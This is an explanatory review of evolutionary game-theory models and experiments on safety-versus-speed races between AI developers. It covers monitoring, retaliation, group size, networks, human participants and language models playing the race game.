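If the detection probability is 50%, an always safe developer facing an unsafe one gets the whole income of 4 in the half of rounds when its rival is detected, and the slower developer's share of 1.6 in the other half. After the cost of precautions, that averages 1.8 per round. The unsafe rival gets 2.4 when it escapes detection, which averages 1.2. With this much monitoring, the safe developer earns more even before any setback.

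A conditionally safe developer gives up this advantage after the first round, because it then becomes unsafe too and inspectors catch it half the time. In a quarter of the rounds, neither developer is caught and each earns 2. In another quarter, only the rival is caught and the conditionally safe developer earns 4. It averages 1.5, less than the 1.8 it would have earned by staying safe.

Retaliation, which is meant to deter carelessness, also helps the offender. The unsafe developer averages 1.2 against a rival that stays safe and 1.5 against one that retaliates, because it sometimes has the market to itself when inspectors catch the retaliator. At a speed advantage of 1.5, retaliation helps the offender at any detection probability above 20%. Above about 43%, it also lowers the retaliator's own income.

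With these figures, always safe is risk-dominant when 1 + 1.8 > (1.2 + 1.5) × (1 − p_r), which holds even with no setback risk at all. Conditional safety requires 1 + 1.5 > (1.5 + 1.5) × (1 − p_r), or a risk above 17%. The order of the two strategies reverses at a detection probability of about 38%:

| Detection probability | Always safe spreads above | Conditionally safe spreads above | Safe is better for the group above |
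|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 25% | 50% |
| 20% | 46% | 24% | 48% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | Any risk | 17% | 33% |
| 70% | Any risk | 1% | 2% |

Monitoring lowers both thresholds, so conditional safety does not fail in a well-monitored race. But it becomes weaker than always being safe, and at low risk it can be a liability. The two strategies earn the same when all developers take precautions, so developers may drift from always safe to conditionally safe, which unsafe newcomers displace more easily. A developer that trusts the inspectors to penalize unsafe rivals does better to keep taking precautions itself.

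How far the order reverses depends on how inspections work. The calculation assumes that inspectors catch each unsafe developer independently, so one can profit when the other is caught. In their model of larger groups, Han and colleagues instead assume that an investigation finds either all the unsafe developers in a race or none. With two developers and a 50% chance of detection, this assumption lowers the income of an unsafe pair from 1.5 to 1 each. Conditional safety is then risk-dominant at any positive setback risk, just as always safe is. A developer still earns more by staying safe (1.8) than by retaliating (1).

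Monitoring achieves very little in a short race. An unsafe developer that is caught loses one round's income but keeps its lead and its chance of the prize. In the 100-step example, catching every unsafe developer in every round would lower the threshold for always safe only from 77.5% to 76%. Han and colleagues also consider a longer penalty, in which a developer that is caught loses its income for many later rounds. A long enough penalty has the same effect as certain detection in a long race, but it changes nothing in a short one because the developer can still win the prize. To influence a short race, a monitor has to slow the offender down or keep it from winning.

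Han and colleagues warn that monitoring can reduce welfare when the setback risk is low or intermediate, and that developers' average payoff peaks at an intermediate level of monitoring when the risk is higher. As before, welfare here means the developers' average payoff. It includes the earnings developers lose when inspectors catch unsafe work, but not the harm to outsiders that monitoring might prevent.

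### More than two developers

Conditional safety becomes a stricter rule in a group of N developers, because a single unsafe developer is enough to make all the conditionally safe ones stop taking precautions.

For groups, the test for risk dominance adds up a strategy's payoffs over every possible mixture of the two strategies. In a short race, a safe developer receives part of the prize only when all N are safe, and its share is then B/(NW) per round. Unsafe developers always win, and they split the prize among themselves. A lone unsafe developer gets sB/W per round, one of two gets half of that, one of three gets a third, and so on. The sum of these shares is sB/W × H_N, where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N. A safe strategy is risk-dominant when

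B/(NW) > (1 − p_r) × H_N × sB/W, which simplifies to p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s).

For two developers, N × H_N is 3 and the formula is the same as before. For five developers, N × H_N is about 11.4, and the threshold rises to 94% at a speed advantage of 1.5. The group still does better safe when the risk is above 33%, so the dilemma zone covers most of the range. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins. Conditional safety again has the same threshold as always safe, because it cannot win against either one unsafe rival or four.

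In long races, by contrast, conditional safety is risk-dominant when the setback risk is above c/b, whatever the size of the group. A conditionally safe developer earns b/N − c in a fully safe group and b/N in each of the N − 1 mixed groups, where everyone soon becomes unsafe, for a total of b − c. An always unsafe developer earns b/N in each of the N mixtures, for a total of b, reduced by the setback risk. The risk above which safety benefits the developers as a group is Nc/b, which rises with group size because each developer gets a smaller share of the market but still pays the full cost of precautions.

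For long races among larger groups, Han and colleagues raise the income b from 4 to 6. With an income of 4, five safe developers would earn 0.8 each and pay 1 for precautions, so they would lose money. At an income of 6, a cost of 1 and no detection, the thresholds are:

| Developers in the race | Short race: either safe strategy spreads above | Long race: always safe spreads above | Long race: conditionally safe spreads above | Long race: safe is better for the group above |
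|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 48% | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% | 17% | 83% |

In the last row, unconditional safety among five developers survives only if a setback is nearly certain, while conditional safety spreads at a risk of 17%. The exemption for retaliators matters even more here than it did in pairs. In every mixed group, the conditionally safe developers are unsafe for almost the whole race but face no setback risk in the model. If they bore the same risk as the others, their threshold would be Nc/b, or 83% for five developers, which is still below the 99% for unconditional safety.

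Risk dominance also doesn't measure how much unsafe work the rule itself causes in a mixed population. Suppose 90% of developers are conditionally safe, 10% are always unsafe, and groups form at random. Among pairs, 81% consist of two conditional developers and stay safe. Among groups of five, only 59% have no unsafe member. In the other 41%, everyone ends up unsafe, including up to four developers who would have taken precautions if the rest of the group had. If the conditional developers were always safe instead, only 10% of developers would skip precautions.

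A less sensitive rule, such as retaliating only when half the group is unsafe, would limit this spread but let a lone offender keep its advantage. Han and colleagues do not test such rules. In a short race, the choice of rule would make little difference to who wins, because the offender is already ahead after the first round.

### When a setback also harms rivals

Han and colleagues extend the model so that a safe or conditionally safe developer loses a fraction γ of its payoff whenever its always unsafe rival suffers a setback. At γ = 0 the setback harms only the unsafe developer, and at γ = 1 the other developer loses its whole payoff too.

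Shared harm does not strengthen the case for safety in this model. It leaves the short-race thresholds unchanged, because a developer that has lost the prize has almost nothing left to lose. In a long race, it makes safety harder to establish. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, the threshold for conditional safety rises from 25% at γ = 0 to 33% at γ = 0.5 and 50% at γ = 1. The threshold for always safe rises from 64% to 74%.

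This happens because the additional loss falls on the unsafe developer's rival. An always unsafe developer already loses everything in its own setback, so harm to its rival gives it no further reason to take care. The rival becomes poorer, and since developers copy the successful, fewer of them copy the rival. At γ = 1 the threshold for conditional safety equals the group's own threshold, because a retaliator then faces the same risk as the developer it retaliates against. This removes the overshoot, and Han and colleagues count its removal as an improvement in welfare.

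This extension models shared harm in only one direction. An unsafe developer's setback can hurt its conditionally safe rival, but when the rival retaliates by dropping its own precautions, the offender faces no added danger. The model therefore leaves out the fear a developer might reasonably have of accidents caused by rivals it provoked into dropping their precautions. In the abstract of the journal version, Han and colleagues describe their results as robust to collective setbacks and to larger numbers of developers. That is correct for the overall pattern of zones, but it does not show that shared danger cannot support reciprocity.

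### Networks and unequal developers

In the simulations described so far, every developer competes with every other and can copy any of them. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead places developers on networks, where each races against and copies only its neighbours. The paper compares the strategies of always being safe and always being unsafe, and leaves out conditional strategies.

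A regular grid, on which every developer has four neighbours, hardly changes the outcome, but networks with hubs, which are a few very well-connected developers, change it considerably. In short races, hubs reduce unsafe development across much of the dilemma zone, and they reduce it more when a developer's neighbours also tend to compete with each other. In long races, hubs make unsafe development more common where developers gain from it, and sometimes outside that region too.

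The improvement from hubs depends on unequal earnings as well as on the pattern of connections. In these simulations, a developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, so a hub can accumulate far more than its neighbours and attract many imitators. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divide each developer's total by its number of links, most of the improvement disappears.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also fix some developers as permanently safe, starting with the best connected, the hubs. In the dilemma zone of a short race, fixing the hubs sharply reduces unsafe development in the rest of the population, while extending this to moderately connected developers adds less. In a long race with 1,000 developers, fixing only the largest hub is enough to make everyone safe in most runs. The same intervention can also suppress unsafe development where developers would have earned more by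 being unsafe.

This counts in favour of unconditional restraint, which does badly in a population of equals. A safe developer that loses to one unsafe rival may still succeed overall if it competes in many markets, and others may copy it for that reason. Conditional strategies might add little to this advantage in short races. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect them to have little or no effect in short races and a larger effect in long ones, at least in populations without hubs, but they did not run the simulations.

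These networks resemble an industry with hundreds of firms, in which a few large ones compete in many markets and most compete in only a few. But in a race among four or five leading AI companies, each competes with all the others, so none is a hub. Such a race is closest to the fully connected population in which the original thresholds hold.

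## The advantage of making the first unsafe move

In the models of Han and colleagues, a developer that responds to its rival always starts out safe. Fernández Domingos and Han add a fourth strategy, the unsafe-first reciprocator, which plays unsafe in the first round and then copies its rival. They include it because many participants in their experiment opened unsafe and then reacted to their rival. They call it "Conditionally Antisocial Safe". *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) uses the term "suspicious" for strategies that begin with defection and then respond to the other player.

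The new strategy differs from conditional safety only in its opening move. With it in the model, always safe is never stable, and conditional safety is stable only at high risk.

### The rules in full

A race still lasts at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. It therefore has a 20% chance of lasting exactly five rounds, 16% of lasting six and 12.8% of lasting seven. Whoever is ahead at the end wins the prize of 100, and tied developers get 50 each.

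Only a sole or tied winner can suffer a setback. The probability is the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that winner was unsafe. If the maximum risk is 90%, a winner that was unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 30% chance of losing the prize and all its income.

A lead of half a step is thus worth the whole prize, while one unsafe round adds only a little risk.

### One unsafe round against an always safe rival

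In a nine-round race against an always safe developer, an unsafe-first reciprocator earns 2.4 in the first round and moves half a step ahead. It then copies its rival's safe choice in the other eight rounds and earns 8 more in total. It finishes with 9.5 steps to its rival's 9, so it wins the prize, which brings its earnings to 110.4 before any setback.

The reciprocator was unsafe in only one of nine rounds, so even at a maximum risk of 90% its chance of a setback is 10%. Its expected payoff is 110.4 × 0.9, or about 99, compared with 59 for mutual safety. The always safe developer gets 8.6. Averaged over races of every length, the reciprocator's payoff is about 97, and would still be about 96 if the maximum risk were 100%.

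Once this strategy is available, mutual unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any level of risk. When the only alternative was to be unsafe throughout, two always safe developers had no reason to change if the risk was above 51.5%. A developer that is unsafe just once gets the same prize as one that is unsafe throughout, but takes only a fraction of the risk.

The advantage depends on the winner taking the whole prize. If the two developers divided the prize in proportion to their progress, the reciprocator's share in the nine-round race would be 51.4 instead of 100. Its expected payoff would be about 58 if the maximum risk were 60% and 56 if it were 90%, slightly less than it could have earned by staying safe.

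### Two reciprocators out of step

A conditionally safe rival does respond to the unsafe opening, copying it in round two while the unsafe-first reciprocator copies the rival's safe one. They keep swapping moves each round until the race ends, so every round has one safe and one unsafe developer. Neither strategy can break the pattern. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes the same deadlock between two tit-for-tat players after a mistake, but here the opening moves alone cause it.

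The winner depends on when the race happens to stop. After an odd number of rounds, the unsafe-first reciprocator has had one more unsafe turn and is half a step ahead. After an even number, the two are level. With a maximum risk of 60%, the expected payoffs for the five shortest races are:

| Rounds | Chance of this length | Result | Unsafe-first reciprocator | Conditionally safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
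| 5 | 20% | Unsafe-first wins | 69.4 | 6.6 |
| 6 | 16% | Tie | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| 7 | 12.8% | Unsafe-first wins | 73.2 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 10.2% | Tie | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| 9 | 8.2% | Unsafe-first wins | 76.3 | 12.6 |

Fernández Domingos and Han estimate payoffs like these by simulating 10,000 races for each pairing, but one can also sum the series exactly. Over all race lengths, the unsafe-first reciprocator's expected payoff is 91.8 − 50.2 × p_r, where p_r is the maximum setback risk. That is about 62 at a risk of 60% and about 47 at 90%. A conditionally safe developer gets 59 against another conditionally safe developer, so opening unsafely is better only when the maximum risk is below about 65%.

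At 60%, the opener gains less than 3 by its choice while its rival's expected payoff falls from 59 to about 27.

That narrow gain also depends on the rule that races last at least five rounds. Under this rule, 56% of races end on an odd round, which favours the opener. If the minimum were six rounds, 56% would end on an even round. At a risk of 60%, the unsafe opening would then have an expected payoff of 59.7, compared with 60 for mutual safety, and conditional safety would be stable. The result at 60% is therefore weak evidence about real races, whose length nobody fixes in this way. The results at 10% and 90% have much wider margins.

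Retaliation deters a developer that opens unsafe far more than it deterred an always unsafe one, whose payoff it barely changed. At a risk of 90%, the opener's expected payoff is about 97 against an always safe rival and 47 against a conditionally safe one. Part of this drop comes from races that end in a tie. The rest comes from the opener's own rule of answering each unsafe move with another, which makes it play unsafe five times instead of once in a nine-round race.

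### Which strategies are stable at each risk

Two unsafe-first reciprocators are unsafe in every round, since each opens that way and then copies the other. Their races are identical to those of two always unsafe developers, and so are races between one of each. Here are the expected payoffs at a maximum risk of 60%:

| Payoff at 60% risk | Against always safe | Against conditionally safe | Against always unsafe | Against unsafe-first |
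|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Conditionally safe | 59 | 59 | 16.6 | 26.6 |
| Always unsafe | 48.6 | 47.4 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Unsafe-first | 101.8 | 61.6 | 27.2 | 27.2 |

And at 90%:

| Payoff at 90% risk | Against always safe | Against conditionally safe | Against always unsafe | Against unsafe-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 59 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Conditionally safe | 59 | 59 | 16.6 | 22.4 |
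| Always unsafe | 12.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe-first | 97.4 | 46.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

A strategy is an equilibrium against itself if no other entry in its column is higher than its own. At 60%, always unsafe and unsafe-first are both equilibria, but conditional safety is not, because an unsafe-first rival gets 61.6 against it, more than conditional safety gets against itself. At 90%, only conditional safety is an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han report these results and find that at 10% the equilibria are again the two unsafe strategies. Always safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three levels.

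Solving for the points where the best response changes fills in the levels between:

| Maximum setback risk | Strategies that are equilibria against themselves |
|---|---|
| Below 61% | Always unsafe, unsafe-first |
| 61% to 65% | Always unsafe |
| 65% to 76% | Always unsafe, conditionally safe |
| Above 76% | Conditionally safe |

Developers are jointly better off if they all take safety precautions whenever the risk is above about 13%. Between 13% and 65%, they would gain from mutual safety, but none of the four strategies can sustain it.

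The four strategies also don't cover everything a developer might do. Even at a risk of 90%, a developer that abandons its precautions after four rounds does better against a conditionally safe rival than one that stays safe. Conditional safety is the only equilibrium at that risk when developers choose among these four strategies, but it would not be an equilibrium if they could also abandon their precautions late.

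### Which strategies last in the simulations

Fernández Domingos and Han's simulations show which strategies a population spends most of its time playing, whereas an equilibrium shows only where it could settle. The simulations use 100 developers, an intensity of selection of 2 and a 1% chance of switching strategy at random. The always-unsafe strategy dominates when the maximum risk is below about 20%, the unsafe-first reciprocator dominates between about 20% and 60%, and conditional safety dominates above that.

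Only the second of these changes affects behaviour much. *Humans Are More Diverse* reconstructs the model and reports a predicted share of unsafe choices of 99.2% at a risk of 10%, 98.0% at 60% and 1.9% at 90%. The unsafe-first reciprocator would act safely with a safe partner, but in a population of its own kind every partner is unsafe.

The two unsafe strategies earn the same against each other, so which is more common depends on how they do against the occasional safe newcomer. If the newcomer is always safe, the unsafe-first reciprocator does better once the risk is above about 10%, since a single unsafe round is enough to win. If the newcomer is conditionally safe, the always-unsafe strategy does better up to a risk of about 39%, because it wins every race, while the reciprocator ties in almost half of them. In the simulations, the more common strategy changes at a risk of about 20%,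 which is between these two figures.

Always unsafe remains an equilibrium up to 76%, but the simulated population moves away from it at about 60%. One reason is that an always unsafe population can drift towards unsafe-first, because developers who switch do no worse. Above 61%, a conditionally safe newcomer does better against an unsafe-first developer than another unsafe-first developer would, so conditionally safe developers can spread once enough of the population has drifted.

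As in long races, drift can also undermine safety by making always-safe developers common enough for a less careful one to exploit. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) call the same route out of tit-for-tat an indirect invasion.

In the four-strategy race, the unsafe-first reciprocator is the invader that benefits from drift. At a risk of 90%, an always unsafe newcomer does badly against both safe strategies, so drift does not help it invade. An unsafe-first newcomer gets 97.4 from each always safe developer and 46.6 from each conditionally safe one, which averages more than 59 once about a quarter of the population is always safe. At a risk of 70%, an always safe share of about 5% is enough. The invaders do poorly when they meet each other, and conditionally safe developers then displace them. Only 1.9% of choices in the reconstructed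 model are unsafe at a risk of 90%, so these invasions must be rare or short.

These results assume that developers copy successful strategies fairly reliably. The four strategies become more equally common when developers often switch at random, and the leading strategy dominates less completely when selection is weak, meaning that success has little effect on which strategies developers copy.

### Why conditional safety wins at high risk

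Fernández Domingos and Han attribute the result at 90% to the loser ending up better off than the winner. A conditionally safe developer finishes half a step behind an always unsafe one. Because it loses the race, it faces no setback and keeps its income of 16.6, while the winner can expect only 11.8.

This advantage is strange for a safety strategy, because in a nine-round race the conditionally safe developer skips precautions in eight rounds and escapes the consequences by finishing second. Further analysis should test how much of the strategy's success depends on escaping them this way.

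Suppose a setback could also strike a loser, with a probability that depends on the loser's own unsafe choices. At a maximum risk of 90%, the conditionally safe developer's payoff against an always unsafe rival would fall from 16.6 to about 3.3. An always unsafe developer gets 6.8 against the same rival, so always unsafe would become an equilibrium again, and would stay one up to a risk of about 92%.

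Conditional safety would also be an equilibrium above the same 65% risk as before, because any developer that tries to exploit it with one of the other strategies wins or ties, and so already faces the setback under the original rule. The risk above which conditional safety is risk-dominant against unsafe-first, the other reciprocator, would rise only slightly, from about 63% under the original rule to about 65% under the new one.

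So the exemption for losers helps a population become conditionally safe, because it rewards the first developer to try conditional safety among rivals that are always unsafe. A conditionally safe population doesn't need the exemption to stay safe, so an industry that was already careful could remain so without it.

### If a disaster struck everyone

That change is even harder if a disaster ruins the loser along with the winner. Suppose it does, and the winner's unsafe choices still determine the risk. At a maximum risk of 90%, a developer facing an always unsafe rival would expect 6.8 from acting unsafely too, 1.7 from being conditionally safe, and 0.5 from always being safe. The order is the same at every risk below 100%, because the loser is ruined whenever the winner is and so might as well compete for the prize. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes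 the same point about waiting, which no longer protects a developer from the leader's failure if that failure ruins everyone.

Mutual unsafe development would therefore be an equilibrium at any level of risk. Mutual conditional safety would also be an equilibrium when the risk is above 65%, because the prospects of a developer that tries to exploit its rival are unchanged. At high risk, which equilibrium developers reached would depend on what they expected each other to do.

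In the remaining case, both developers' choices contribute to the risk of a common disaster. The probability depends on the unsafe share of all choices in the race and reaches its maximum only if both developers are unsafe throughout. A rival that retaliates by being unsafe now also endangers the developer that was unsafe first. At a maximum risk of 90%, an always unsafe developer has an expected payoff of about 67 against an always safe rival, compared with 59 from mutual safety, but only about 19 against a conditionally safe rival. The threat of retaliation therefore determines whether being unsafe throughout is worthwhile, which it never did when each developer bore only its own risk.

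Common danger works less well against a single unsafe opening. The two reciprocators still alternate, but the opener's extra unsafe turn no longer raises its own risk above its rival's, so opening unsafe is advantageous up to a risk of about 71% instead of 65%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that common danger can also support restraint between firms that adjust their speed continuously, when a disaster would end both firms' profits.

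## How people and language models play the race

Simulated developers follow their strategies exactly, but people are less consistent. Economists have measured how closely people match what others do, and those measurements help explain what happened when several hundred people played the race for money.

### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

In a standard group experiment, each of four people receives 20 tokens. A token is worth 1 to a player who keeps it, while a token put into a common project pays 0.4 to each of the four. The group receives 1.6 for every token contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing.

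Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Half of them were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. About 30% were free riders, who gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly, and most conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the rest of their group.

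This small shortfall matters when the game is repeated. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, put the same questions to 140 students, who also played ten rounds in groups that changed at random every round. This time 55% were conditional cooperators and 23% free riders. Average contributions began at about 8 tokens and fell in all six sessions.

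Contributions can decline even without free riders to discourage everyone else. Fischbacher and Gächter simulated groups in which every player gave the students' average response, which was 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token the others gave on average, and contributions still fell. If such players expect others to repeat their last contribution, a group that starts at 8 tokens gives about 4.4 in the next round and 2.8 in the one after, and ends up near 1.7. Simulated players who matched others exactly kept contributing at the original level. The real decline was slower than this calculation implies, partly because the students revised their expectations gradually.

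The conditionally safe developer in the race models matches its rival exactly, which few people do. A race offers only two choices, so a developer can't be slightly less safe than its rival in a single round. But it can still match imperfectly over many rounds by sometimes answering a safe choice with an unsafe one.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 papers on the two-player prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. People cooperate more when another round is more likely, but the effect is small until they have played several repeated games. For one set of payoffs, raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% raises predicted cooperation in the opening round from 49% to 62% in a person's first game. In the fifteenth game, the same change raises it from 20% to 81%.

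Even practised players often fail to cooperate when cooperation is an equilibrium. By the seventh game, they cooperated in 49% of opening rounds where an equilibrium could support cooperation, compared with 14% where none could. The cooperation rate was 56% where cooperation was also risk-dominant, though most people still defected in some of those experiments. People playing a single race without practice are therefore unlikely to behave as the game's equilibria predict.

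### The race with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each participant played one race as a company and, after every round, saw the rival's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The prize of 100 was worth £2, the same as the fixed fee for taking part.

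The experiment used maximum setback risks of 10%, 60% and 90%. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main expectations. They expected people to act more safely at 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they acted unsafely. To measure that attitude, they had each participant choose one of six gambles before the race.

Neither expectation held. Participants made unsafe choices 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%, whereas in the simulation with strong selection the rate falls from 98% to 2%. Their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race. Inexperience may partly explain why the rate of unsafe choices did not change, since people in the prisoner's dilemma data respond weakly to a game's conditions the first time they play it.

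At a maximum risk of 10%, the unsafe share was 64%. Fernández Domingos and Han added this risk level after revising their model because of the many unsafe openings. The revised model predicted a clearer difference at lower risk, and the extra 8 percentage points are in that direction.

The comparison between risk levels is weaker than it looks, though. The 10% races took place later, and 69% of their participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% races and 43% in the 90% races. The simple test that finds a significant difference also treats the two members of each pair as independent, although they could react to each other. The differences between risk levels are no longer statistically significant when the analysis accounts for this and for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

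### What predicted an unsafe choice

Neither registered expectation was supported, so Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an unsafe choice. These odds are the probability of an unsafe choice divided by the probability of a safe one, so a 60% probability of an unsafe choice means odds of 1.5.

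The rival's last choice was the strongest predictor of whether a participant chose unsafely. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after an unsafe choice by the rival as after a safe one. Given that 58% of all participants' choices were unsafe, this ratio implies that they chose unsafely roughly 47% of the time after a safe choice by the rival and 67% of the time after an unsafe one.

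Participants who made an unsafe choice in the first round had about 24% higher odds of choosing unsafely in later rounds than those who started safely, after adjusting for the other factors, though this estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. A participant's own choice in the previous round made no clear difference.

The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, emphasizes race position, for which the evidence is thinner. After a round in which both players were safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%. A player must choose unsafe in two more rounds than the rival to gain a full step. The estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is not significant when the regression leaves out the opening choice (p = 0.113).

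The pattern also reverses in some situations. For a participant who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, each step ahead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19%. A simpler regression, which assumes that position has the same effect in every situation, shows no clear effect. So the data support a fear of falling behind when both players have just been safe, but not as a general rule.

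All these factors together explain little of what people did. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalyses the same data and predicts each choice from the state of the race with 54% accuracy when safe and unsafe choices count equally, compared with 50% for guessing. It also groups participants by their behaviour over the whole race. About half fall into a group that typically opened unsafe and then responded to the rival, and 39% into a group that started cautiously. The groups overlap considerably, but they give some support to including an unsafe-first reciprocator in the model.

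### Why the findings do not establish causes

A rival's last choice is partly a response to what the participant did earlier. Suppose a participant is unsafe most of the time, whatever the rival does, and the rival copies those choices. The participant will then often be unsafe after the rival was unsafe, even though only the rival is copying. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore describe their results as associations and note that their analyses were exploratory.

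Their preregistered regression allows for some pairs being more careless than others throughout the race. In this regression, after a participant chooses safely, an unsafe choice by the rival raises the odds of an unsafe response by a factor of 1.3, compared with 1.8 in the equivalent exploratory regression. The lower estimate narrowly misses statistical significance. It may also be too low, because copying is one reason some pairs become more careless.

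In the preregistered regression, participants were also less likely to make an unsafe choice if their previous choice had been unsafe, with the odds falling by almost half. The exploratory regression shows no such effect. Two reasonable analyses of the same choices therefore give different results on whether people tended to alternate, and their results match only on the direction of the response to a rival.

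An experiment could settle the question by pairing people with a computer whose choices are fixed in advance. Because the computer would not be responding to the participant, any difference in what people did after its safe and unsafe choices would be an effect of those choices.

The experiment also did not vary the competition. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize. An unsafe choice also earned more in every round, so a participant who only wanted the higher income would have behaved much like one who feared losing the race. Separating the two motives would require a version without the prize or without a rival.

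### How much noise the simulation needs

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for settings that would make their four-strategy simulation match participants' choices. Strong selection, with an intensity of 2, fits badly because it predicts almost no unsafe choices at a risk of 90%. The best fit has an intensity of 0.01, with developers switching to a random strategy 5% of the time. At that intensity, a developer has a 62% chance of copying a rival whose race earned 50 more, compared with 50% by pure chance.

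With so much noise, all four strategies remain fairly common at every level of risk. If they were exactly equally common, half of all choices in a nine-round race would be unsafe, however high the risk. The observed shares of 56% to 64% are not far from half. Noisy versions of many other models would also predict a share near half, so the fit is weak evidence that people use these four strategies. The model does correctly predict that unsafe choices are most common at a risk of 10%.

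The experiment is a more serious problem for the strong-selection model's confident predictions, because participants were unsafe more than half the time even when the risk was 90%. People might learn to be safe over many races, as they learn to cooperate in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but a company developing a technology for the first time has not had that practice.

### Language models in the same game

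In August 2026, Fernández Domingos, Han and ten other researchers published *Humans Are More Diverse*, which compares these participants with seven large language models. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself under the same rules and levels of risk.

The researchers measured how closely each model's choices followed its rival's. For each model, they trained a program to predict its choices from the player's own last choice, the rival's last choice, the gap between them, the maximum risk and the round number. The last column of the table gives the share of the program's predictive weight given to the rival's last choice.

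| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% (misleading) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but its choices were only weakly related to its rival's. Claude Sonnet 5 followed its rival's choices about as closely as people did, but was unsafe less than half as often as they were.

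The figure for Claude Opus 5 needs careful interpretation because the rival's last choice did little more than indicate the level of risk. Both copies of the model were unsafe in almost every choice at a maximum risk of 10% and in almost none at 90%. The model's overall share of unsafe choices, 33%, suggests that it was also careful at 60%. This pattern is the best one for the pair, since two developers earn more by both being safe once the risk exceeds about 13%, but it doesn't show that the model worked this out.

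Some models responded to risk much more than people did. Gemini-3-Flash chose the unsafe option every time when the risk was 10%, 72% of the time when it was 60%, and 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it between 12% and 15% of the time at all three risk levels.

Races between identical copies of a model reveal little about conditional safety. If both copies take precautions throughout, neither has a reason to retaliate, so an always safe model and a conditionally safe one look the same. Researchers would have to race a careful model against an unsafe rival to find out whether it would skip precautions too.

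The instructions also have a very large effect on models' choices. The researchers told each model that its company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Changing the executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no relationship with their unsafe choices. A description in the prompt is closer to an order than to a personality trait, so this comparison does not show that models have stronger attitudes to risk than people do.

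### Races with three to five models

The researchers also ran races among three, four and five copies, using only the two OpenAI models:

| Share of unsafe choices | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily less careful as the group grew. This is only weak evidence against Han and colleagues' prediction that safety is harder to sustain in larger groups, because each combination of model, risk and group size had just ten races and there was no matching set of two-player races.

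Changing the group size also changed the payoffs. The income available in each round stayed at 4, and five companies that all take precautions lose money at that level. A model might therefore behave differently with five players because precautions had become unprofitable, rather than because it had more rivals to watch.

These races illustrate why the effect of falling behind is hard to measure. Without any description of an executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which resembles a fear of falling behind. When it was given descriptions of the most risk-seeking executives, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. *Humans Are More Diverse* suggests that the reversal comes from selection, because unsafe choices move a player forward, so the leaders tend to be players that were already careless. The same process could hide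 or distort any effect of race position among people.

### Knowing the rules without following the race

A model can choose "safe" or "unsafe" in the correct format without understanding what is happening in the race. To check for this, the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, questions about the rules and about particular situations in the game. They collected 685 answers:

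| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Work out the final result | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a round | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The model could repeat rules, such as that an unsafe choice advances a company by 1.5 steps, but it often could not give the companies' positions after several rounds. Repeating the rules is therefore a poor test of strategic play, because a player that loses track of the race cannot reliably judge whether it is behind or how much risk it has accumulated.

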